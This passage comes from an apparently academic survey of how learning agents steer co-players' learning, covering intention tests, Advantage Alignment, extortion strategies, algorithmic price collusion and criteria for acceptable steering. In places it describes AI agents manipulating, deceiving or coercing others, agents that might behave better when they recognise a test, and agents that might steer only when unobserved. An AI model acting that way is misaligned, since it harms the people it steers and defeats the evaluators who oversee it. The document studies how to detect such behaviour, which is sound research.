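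In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) discuss the same choice for systems that affect people. They prefer to compare a person with an estimate of how that person would have changed without the system, rather than with the person's initial state. For a learning co-player, that means comparing it with another trained copy rather than with its starting policy.

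### Noise and unequal opportunities

Results from only a few runs can be misleading. Garcia Segura and colleagues ran ten seeds for the naive pairs in chicken, instead of their usual five, because each run settled on one of two opposite outcomes. If the two are equally likely, there is a 1 in 32 chance that five baseline runs all favour the seat that the shaper later takes, which would make the shaper appear to have no effect. It helps to use the same random seeds in both arms, as Krueger and colleagues did for recommenders with and without population-based training, but the runs become less comparable once the agents start to behave differently.

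Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, show how a difference in procedure can also look like influence. They compared language models prompted to persuade, deceive or coerce another model with models that had no such prompt. In tests where the other model had to approve a request, unprompted runs ended at its first decision, but prompted runs continued after a rejection. If the other model approved 10% of requests at random, it would approve at least one in four attempts 34% of the time, whatever the agent wrote. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates include this effect.

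The paper reports the effect of giving a model the prompt and the effect in runs where the model tried to exert influence. Only the first is based on controlled assignment, because the models decided whether to attempt influence and may have done so mainly when it looked likely to work. For coercion, approval rose by 6 percentage points across all prompted runs and by 15 points in runs with a valid attempt.

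In a setting closer to steering a learner, two research agents shared a forum. Prompting one to persuade the other raised the other's rate of changing research direction by 21 points. This shows that the models can influence another agent's research when asked, but not whether they would do so unprompted.

### Several co-players at once

Replacing one agent at a time can miss an effect that two agents have together. Suppose a co-player learns to yield if either of two agents fights it, and both of them fight it. Replacing only one with a peaceful reference changes nothing, so neither agent seems to affect what the co-player learns. The evaluator also has to replace both together, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional agent.

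When every agent learns at the same time, an evaluator cannot tell from large changes alone who caused them. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network of Generalist and Specialist Large Language* (2026) measures how much each model's beliefs change per round and how consistently they move in one direction. It notes that neither measure can establish who influences whom, and uses a separate measure of outgoing influence. Influence can also be indirect, as when one agent changes a second, which then changes a third. A paired run captures this indirect influence if the evaluator retrains the whole group, but not if the evaluator replays the second agent's recorded moves.

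### Reading the shaping term

If an agent's update rule contains an explicit shaping term, an evaluator can compare its size with that of the rest of the gradient. The term's direction shows whether the policy change it produces would help or hurt the co-player. During the drift in the tandem game, for example, the shaping term was −0.45 and the rest of the gradient was 0.20, so the shaping term determined which way the LOLA rider moved.

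With several co-players, Advantage Alignment's extra term can also show which of them the update favours. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) writes the term as a sum with one part for each co-player. If an action helps one co-player and hurts another equally, the parts cancel and the term is zero, although the action affects both.

M-FOS and ShapeLLM have no separate term that measures steering. An evaluator can instead calculate their policy gradient twice, with and without the rewards that arrive after the co-player's update. In the two-episode prisoner's dilemma, all of the gradient towards cooperation comes from these later rewards. In other games, the later rewards may also reflect investments unrelated to the co-player. To isolate steering, the evaluator would have to recalculate them with a co-player whose learning did not depend on the agent's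 moves.

Gradients show what an update encourages, but not whether the agent succeeds. Researchers also need to measure them throughout training, because Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) can turn off its shaping after the agents have already learned to reciprocate.

### Influence without incentive

An agent influences others whenever they see its actions and react to them. In Xie and colleagues' driving simulation, the other car copied the lane the agent had last used. If the agent used both lanes equally often, its influence would be 0.69 nats, the maximum, although it had nothing to gain from steering the other car. The agent that always fights in hawk-dove gains 22.4 points by steering but scores zero on the same measure. Influence therefore ranks these two agents in the wrong order when it is used to detect an incentive to steer.

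An agent may also have an incentive to steer another's learning but fail to do so. A paired run may then show no difference, even if the agent would succeed with more experience or another partner.

Carroll and colleagues draw a similar distinction for manipulation, which they describe in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They point out that an incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for manipulation. A system with random parameters has a tiny chance of behaving manipulatively, and a language model might copy manipulative behaviour from human text without gaining any reward from it. In their usage, a system has "intent" if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They warn that checking for intent may require access to the system's model of the world and to what it values.

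### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in a way that an evaluator can test. An agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it had that outcome been guaranteed. In their example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway.

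Formally, suppose an agent follows policy $\pi$, and $\hat\pi$ is a policy it could have followed instead. The main condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_\pi}\big]$$

where $U$ is the agent's utility and $Y_\pi$ means that the variables $Y$ take the values they would have had under $\pi$. Ward and colleagues also require $Y$ to contain nothing unnecessary, which excludes side effects, and they allow the guarantee to apply only in some circumstances.

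In hawk-dove, always fighting earns 32.4. Giving way for two rounds and then fighting earns only 28.1, because the co-player still needs two fights before it yields. If the co-player were guaranteed to yield from round three whatever the agent did, the second plan would earn $1 + 0.9 + 32.4 = 34.3$, more than fighting from the start. The guarantee removes the agent's reason to fight in the first two rounds, so by this definition the agent fought in order to make the co-player yield.

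By the same test, a naive learner whose defections teach its co-player to defect does not intend that effect, because it would still defect if the co-player were certain to learn defection anyway. But the test does not distinguish harmful steering from reciprocity. An ordinary agent that cooperates with grim would defect if grim were certain to keep cooperating, so by this test it intends to keep grim cooperative.

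Ward and colleagues prove that intention requires the same path in the causal diagram as an instrumental control incentive. But an incentive depends on what optimal policies would gain, while intention depends on why this agent chose its policy. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls their definition of intention behavioural rather than mentalistic, and uses a version of it to judge designs. By that standard, the steering in M-FOS is intentional because its designers built it to steer. A developer who adds population-based training only to tune a learning rate does not have steering as a purpose.

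### Behavioural tests

The definition suggests guaranteeing the outcome to see whether the agent changes what it does. Ward and colleagues applied this test to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game with a coin at the end of each level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not its reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course.

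When told to make a user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting once the user had mentioned bananas, but continued when the user mentioned apples instead.

For steering, the test needs a situation where the intended play and the steering play differ, as in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma against one's own last move. The opening of hawk-dove is suitable because giving way earns 1 and fighting earns 0. An evaluator could give the agent the co-player's exact rule and compare four versions:

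- **Ordinary game:** the co-player yields after two fights.
- **Stubborn co-player:** it never yields.
- **Short match:** play ends after two rounds.
- **Guaranteed yielding:** the co-player yields from round three whatever happens.

An agent that opens by fighting is probably steering if it does so only in the ordinary game, but it may just be stubborn if it does so in every version. It could also be fighting as a probe, but giving it the rule removes that explanation because it then has nothing left to find out.

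These tests can still give wrong results. A trained policy may keep fighting in the guaranteed version only because it never met such a co-player in training, and the evaluator may have to retrain it to find out. Ward and colleagues prove that behaviour reveals intention if the agent responds optimally to every change and switches policy only when the new one is strictly better. Real systems meet these conditions at best approximately.

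A change meant to guarantee an outcome can have other effects. For example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have changed what GPT-4 recognised in the request, or how it weighed helpfulness against harm. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that context easily changes a language model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play.

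*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a graded score, the *intention quotient*, which measures from 0 to 1 how close an agent's policy comes to achieving or avoiding a goal. But an agent that fights out of habit could score highly for making its co-player yield, so the evaluator would still need the comparison games.

### Agents that behave differently under test

A test with the wrong co-player may miss steering that would appear in use. A frozen co-player doesn't learn, so the agent has no learning to steer. With another skilled agent, steering may look like cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues' agents, for example, extorted naive learners but cooperated with each other. An evaluator should therefore test an agent with naive learners, agents that adapt within an episode, and co-players like those it will meet in use.

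A capable language model might also recognise a test and behave better during it. Smith and colleagues gave their agents neutral role descriptions and tried to make the scenarios realistic, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Comparing test behaviour with records from ordinary use may reveal a difference, but an agent that could tell a test from ordinary use might also steer only when it expected nobody to examine the records.

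### What different levels of access allow

An evaluator with full access to the agent, its training code and a copy of the co-player can check the objective for paths through the co-player's learning, recalculate updates without the later rewards, retrain the agent under a guarantee, and look for an outer loop that selects on long-run results. For a paired run, the evaluator needs both the agent and a co-player that learns the same way as the real one.

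An evaluator who can run the agent but not look inside it can train co-players with it, swap partners afterwards and run the four versions of hawk-dove. If the co-player is a language model whose answer probabilities are available, the evaluator can also replay the agent's messages with controls. These checks can show that the agent changes its co-players and that its behaviour depends on whether it benefits from the change, but not whether its training rewarded steering. They cover only the situations the evaluator thought to create.

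An evaluator who has only recorded interactions can look for predictive influence. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) measures how much one person's earlier posts improve a language model's predictions of another person's next post, when the model already has the second person's history and the rest of the thread. This requires no experiment, but two people who read the same news outside the thread could seem to influence each other. A measure based on the next post also misses slower effects.

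Records of games may also contain moves that lower the agent's reward just before a co-player's update and raise it afterwards. If this pattern repeats, it is a reason to ask for access to the agent, but probing or an accident of training could also produce it. Comparing co-players that met the agent with those that did not helps only if the agent did not choose its partners, because an agent that sought out the most cooperative players would seem to have taught them to cooperate.

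## Whether to keep reciprocity and teaching

A designer who can show that an agent steers its co-player still has to decide whether to stop the steering. In the experiments above, removing steering often left both agents worse off. LookAhead agents, for instance, mostly defected where LOLA agents reciprocated. Teaching is also steering, because a teacher chooses actions for their effect on what a pupil learns. Much of the evidence for keeping some steering comes from methods that train agents to reciprocate.

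### How Advantage Alignment produces tit-for-tat

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) assumes that the co-player learns to maximise its own return, and that its probability of taking an action rises exponentially with the action's value, meaning the return it expects afterwards. The agent's behaviour affects those returns, so the agent can influence the co-player by changing the values of the co-player's actions.

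The idea comes from an earlier method, LOQA (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes two players who begin the prisoner's dilemma by choosing at random. If the agent starts to repay each move in kind, defection becomes less valuable to the co-player and cooperation more valuable, so the co-player learns to cooperate.

Advantage Alignment gets this effect through the weight that Piche and colleagues used to train language models:

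$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma \Big(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k\Big) A^2_t$$

The extra term multiplies the agent's past advantages (how much better it did than expected) by the co-player's current advantage, and $\beta$ sets the term's strength.

Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both players still choose at random regardless of earlier moves. Each expects 2.25 per round. The agent averages 4 when the co-player cooperates and 0.5 when it defects, 1.75 above or below that expectation. The agent's moves have the same effect on the co-player's payoff. Defecting also earns the agent 1.5 more than cooperating, so its advantages are 0.75 for defecting and −0.75 for cooperating. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the extra term in the second round averages plus or minus $0.81 \times 1.75^2 \approx 2.48$.

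| Co-player's first move | Weight on cooperating next | Weight on defecting next |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −0.75 + 2.48 = 1.73 | 0.75 − 2.48 = −1.73 |
| **Defect** | −0.75 − 2.48 = −3.23 | 0.75 + 2.48 = 3.23 |

Training therefore makes the agent more likely to copy the co-player's last move. If $\beta$ is below about 0.3, the agent's own gain from defecting outweighs the extra term, and it learns to defect whatever the co-player did last. Duque and colleagues trained agents that could remember the whole game, and their average behaviour over ten seeds closely resembled tit-for-tat.

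The paper also proves that the extra term is zero at a Nash equilibrium. Permanent mutual defection is such an equilibrium, so the method has to move agents towards cooperation before they settle into mutual defection.

### Coins, apples and investments

In the Coin Game, Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and with an agent that always cooperated, and an agent that always defected could not exploit them. Duque and colleagues report that these agents performed similarly to LOQA agents. In Aghajohari and colleagues' tests, LOQA agents scored an average of 0.30 with each other, close to the 0.35 for full cooperation, and −0.05 against an agent that always defected. The tests used fixed policies, so they don't show how these agents would treat a co-player that was still learning.

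A designer could instead train each agent on the sum of everyone's rewards, but a negotiation game shows a weakness in this. Two agents each request up to 5 units of every item, and each item is worth 5 to one of them and 1 to the other. Over a pair of items, each agent gets 3.0 if both request the maximum of both items. If each requests only 1 unit of the item the other values more, both get 4.3. If only one does this, it gets 2.7 and the other gets 4.7. Agents trained on summed rewards did well together, but they never learned to retaliate, so ordinary agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by an agent that always requested the maximum.

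In Commons Harvest, a larger test, seven agents eat apples from six bushes, and apples regrow only if other apples remain nearby. The evaluation put five copies of the trained agent with two greedy agents. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a selfish baseline scores 1, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63, ordinary PPO 0.94 and PPO with summed rewards 0.39. Duque and colleagues chose the best of ten seeds, so a typical run may do worse.

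At $\beta = 1$, the setting with the best score, agents guarded bushes, zapped any agent that came near and ate with moderate restraint. At $\beta = 0.5$, most runs produced agents that ate as fast as they could. At $\beta = 2$, most runs produced agents that moved around and left enough apples on each bush for it to recover, which was better for the group.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* applies the method to InvestESG, a simulated economy with five companies and three investors over 100 years. Companies can spend capital on mitigation, which lowers climate risk for everyone, and investors choose which companies to fund. In the original simulation, even investors who cared almost entirely about climate scores made little difference to the outcome. The researchers therefore multiplied the effectiveness of mitigation by 70. Within a middle range of effectiveness,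 mitigation benefits the group but not the company that pays for it. Below that range it benefits nobody, and above it even a selfish company will pay for it.

In the modified economy, Advantage Alignment agents ended with more total wealth than ordinary PPO agents, including those rewarded for climate scores, and spent less on mitigation. They still reduced the final chance of a damaging climate event to 0.48, the lowest the simulation allows, by spending mainly when risk peaked. They also spread investment more evenly across companies. PPO agents trained on summed rewards failed to find the best outcome with more than two companies and two investors, while Advantage Alignment worked with up to ten agents.

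These results are weaker evidence for steering than they appear. In the Advantage Alignment runs, all companies shared one set of parameters and all investors shared another, so agents in the same role were copies of each other. The PPO agents did not share parameters, because sharing made them worse. The researchers also trace some of the cooperation to an estimation error. Early in training, the network that predicts returns lags behind the improving policy, so the agents' past advantages are too high on average. Until the predictions catch up, the extra term rewards actions that help others, much as summed rewards would. Mitigation in the simulated economy is also 70 times as effective as in the original model, so we can infer little from these results about what real companies should spend.

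### Extortion

An agent can also use reciprocity to exploit a co-player. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that force an unequal share of the payoffs on a co-player. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and no discounting, the following strategy makes the agent's gain over mutual defection three times its co-player's.

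| Last round (agent, co-player) | Chance that the agent cooperates next | Change from its last move |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 11/13 | −4/26 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| Defect, cooperate | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 |

The last column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, then subtracts the agent's last move from its chance of cooperating next. Let $s^1$ and $s^2$ be the two players' payoffs in the last round. In every row, the change equals

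$$\tfrac{1}{26}\big[(s^1 - 1) - 3(s^2 - 1)\big]$$

After mutual cooperation, for example, the change is $(2 - 6)/26 = -4/26$. The agent's rate of cooperation must stay between 0 and 1, so over a long game these changes average zero. The agent's average payoff must therefore exceed 1 by three times as much as the co-player's does, however the co-player plays.

If the co-player always cooperates, the agent cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. The agent then averages 41/11 (about 3.73) per round and the co-player 21/11 (about 1.91). If the co-player always defects, both eventually get 1. A co-player that simply improves its own score will therefore learn to cooperate, even though it gets less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Press and Dyson conclude that only a player with a theory of mind about its opponent can do better, because it can refuse the unequal split to make the opponent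 offer a better one.

*The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* points out that an extortion strategy with a factor of 1 instead of 3 can be seen as tit-for-tat. Changing only the probabilities in a rule that teaches a learner to cooperate on equal terms can therefore make it teach the learner to cooperate on bad terms.

Extortion works less well in a population, because two agents using the strategy above end up defecting against each other and earn 1 each. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* reports that extortionate strategies are evolutionarily unstable. An outer loop that tests agents against each other would therefore tend to remove extortioners, but one that tests agents only against naive learners could favour extortioners.

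### The same method with two objectives

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan tested whether trained agents could steer people. Training the agents directly on people would have taken far too many games, so they fitted a neural network to records of human play, trained the agents against that network, and then had them play with real people. The agents steered people in three kinds of task: choosing between options, holding back a response, and playing a game of trust.

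In the trust game, a person decides how much money to give an agent, the amount triples, and the agent decides how much to give back. An agent trained to maximise its own earnings built up people's trust and then betrayed it. An agent trained by the same method to make earnings equal guided people towards fairer outcomes. Banning the method would prevent both results. Judging the method only by its results would allow the second agent, even if people didn't know it was steering them.

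Later work looks for ways to detect such steering. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues replace the network that simulates a person with one that has only four hidden units, so that they can analyse how a pattern of rewards pushes someone's choices. They propose using this analysis to audit reward systems for covert steering. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) tests language models on the choice and trust tasks and finds some easier to manipulate than others.

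### When reciprocity harms a third party

Suppose six customers each buy one item a week from the cheaper of two shops, and split evenly if the prices match. A shop makes 2 per item at the low price and 3 at the high one. Each shop earns 6 per week if both charge the low price and 9 if both charge the high price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 12 and the other earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma for the shops, and tit-for-tat can keep both at the high price. Each shop then earns 3 more per week than if both charged the low price, and the customers together pay 6 more.

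In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found that learning algorithms can collude without communicating. They had Q-learners set prices repeatedly in a standard model of competition between a few firms. The learners consistently charged more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the others punished it for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices. The result held when firms differed in costs or demand, when the number of firms changed, and under several kinds of uncertainty.

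Later theory explains some of this cooperation but leaves doubt about how long it lasts. Duque and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Bertrand, Duque, Calvano and Gidel that a Q-learner can learn to cooperate in the iterated prisoner's dilemma if it trains against itself and starts with optimistic estimates. It learns *Pavlov*, a strategy of repeating a move that scored well and otherwise switching. Dolgopolov, by contrast, proved that only mutual defection stays stable, but his learners cannot remember past moves and so cannot punish a price cut.

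Advantage Alignment could have the same problem. Its extra term includes the advantages of the other agents in training, so two sellers trained with it would have no reason to consider customers outside the game. The investment study avoids this partly by measuring the wealth of every company and investor.

### A fixed rule or a plan

Tit-for-tat always gives the same reply to the same last move, and a learner that plays against it often enough can discover that cooperating brings more reward. But M-FOS stopped reciprocating once the naive learner it was playing had learned to cooperate. An evaluator can look for a plan like M-FOS's by checking whether an agent's reply to the same recent moves changes as its co-player learns.

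Cutting credit at the co-player's next update removes the incentive to plan in this way. The agent can still cooperate with tit-for-tat within an episode, but it has no incentive to reciprocate towards a naive learner, because doing so would benefit the agent only after the learner had changed. A path-specific objective that treats the co-player's weights and notes as delicate has the same limitation. Under either design, an agent can respond to reciprocity but does not learn to reciprocate. A stop-gradient does not teach it to reciprocate either. SOS fades out its shaping only after the agents have learned.

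The designer can supply the rule instead. The simplest choice is tit-for-tat, or the generous version that sometimes cooperates after a defection. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, generosity makes the strategy more stable when players make mistakes, because it stops one accidental defection from causing a long series of reprisals. Another option is to train agents with Advantage Alignment in a laboratory, where they can steer only each other, and then freeze them. The designer could test their influence before release. After release, they would still influence learners, but they would no longer be trained on the results.

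A network with frozen weights can still adapt within an episode if it can follow a long history, so freezing the weights is not enough. Limiting the agent's memory to the last round would prevent this, but extortion needs no more memory than that. An auditor therefore has to check the rule itself. The rule has only five probabilities, so the auditor can calculate what each player would earn if the co-player chose its best reply. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that the formal definition of extortion requires an exact relationship between the probabilities. A slightly altered strategy would not meet the definition but would still take most of the gain, so the auditor should measure how the players split the payoffs.

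### Four tests for acceptable steering

The easiest test is whether the co-player gains. An evaluator can measure this with a paired training run and does not need a theory of manipulation. ShapeLLM's co-player in the stag hunt did much better than naive learners, so the influence on it seems unobjectionable. But a co-player that yields to the extortion strategy above also gains, earning 1.91 instead of 1. The evaluator could compare this with the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, but that requires judging what is fair, which is harder in games where the players start in unequal positions. The two shops also pass the test unless the evaluator includes the effect on their customers.

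Another proposal is to allow only steering that the co-player would consent to if it were fully informed. This explains why covert steering can be wrong even when it benefits someone. A pupil who hires a tutor has agreed to be taught, but a player in the trust game might object to an agent that had practised on a model of human behaviour, even if the agent shared the money fairly. However, this rule could allow extortion, because an extorted player might consent to avoid a payoff of 1. It would also rule out tit-for-tat against a player that always defects, since that player would never consent to it.

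One reply is to ask which rule a player would accept before knowing which side it would be on. A player with an equal chance of being the extortioner or its cooperating victim averages about 2.82, less than the 3 that both players get with tit-for-tat. This test rules out extortion between equals, but not price-fixing, because the customers are on neither side. An agent that can change what its co-player wants might also steer the co-player into consenting.

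A third test requires that the co-player can see the rule. The co-player can then assess the rule and plan around it, as it would with an offer. Threats can pass this test too, since a threat deters only those who know about it. Extortion can also work when the rule is visible, because cooperating remains the best reply to a fixed extortioner. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes experiments in which people played against computer strategies. In long games where people knew they faced a computer but did not know its exact rule, the extortionate strategies earned more than the generous ones. More than half of the extortionate computer players averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

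A player that knows the rule can at least refuse to give in. *Outlearning extortioners* studies "unbending" strategies that can lead an extortioner to accept a fair split. But refusal works only on an extortioner that adapts, and it costs the player money in the meantime. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* finds that extortioners are harder to discipline when beating the other player brings a bonus. A visible rule can also make collusion easier, since a shop that announces it will match any price cut gives its rival less reason to cut prices.

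Under the last proposal, steering is acceptable if the co-player can still choose otherwise. This separates teaching, which usually gives a pupil more options, from coercion, which takes options away. But it doesn't rule out extortion, because an extorted player can still defect in any round. The people in Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's experiments could also choose freely every time, and so could ShapeLLM's co-player, although that co-player may have stopped trying defection.

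The test is stricter if the co-player must also keep its ability to discover better choices. An evaluator could pair the steered co-player with a new partner that always cooperates, then compare how quickly it and an unsteered copy discover that defecting earns more reward. But ordinary teaching might fail this stricter test, because learning a good habit usually makes a learner try alternatives less often.

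### Allowing steering only when the co-player gains

A designer could build the first test into training and give the agent credit for steering only when this also raises the co-player's return. The effect depends on how that rise is measured. If the co-player's return must rise at every update, the rule would stop a LOLA rider from exploiting a naive partner on the tandem. But it would also block part of tit-for-tat, because learning to answer defection with defection lowers the co-player's return before it leads the co-player to cooperate. An agent that could learn to return cooperation but not to retaliate would be easy to exploit.

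The designer could instead compare the co-player's final return with what it would have earned with a naive partner. This allows temporary retaliation and rules out the worst results so far. ShapeLLM, for example, would get no credit for steering its co-player in the prisoner's dilemma, because the co-player earned far less than it would have with a naive partner. But extortion would still pass this test. The table shows the results when an agent demands a given multiple of its co-player's gain over mutual defection and the co-player always cooperates.

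| Extortion factor | Agent's payoff | Co-player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 |
| 100 | 4.31 | 1.03 |

In every row, the co-player earns more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. If a designer rewards the agent for its own return and imposes only this condition, the agent has an incentive to demand almost everything. The main limit on its demands is how well the co-player learns. At a factor of 100, the co-player earns only 0.03 more per round by cooperating than by defecting, and a noisy learner may not notice the difference.

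Capping the agent's gain at a multiple of the co-player's would exclude the later rows. This works in a symmetric game where both players measure payoffs on the same scale. But if one agent's rewards are in dollars and the other's are in points, the ratio depends on the units, and someone has to decide how many points are worth a dollar. The cap also doesn't account for effects on outsiders. The two shops each gain 3 per week from high prices, so they satisfy even a rule requiring exactly equal gains.
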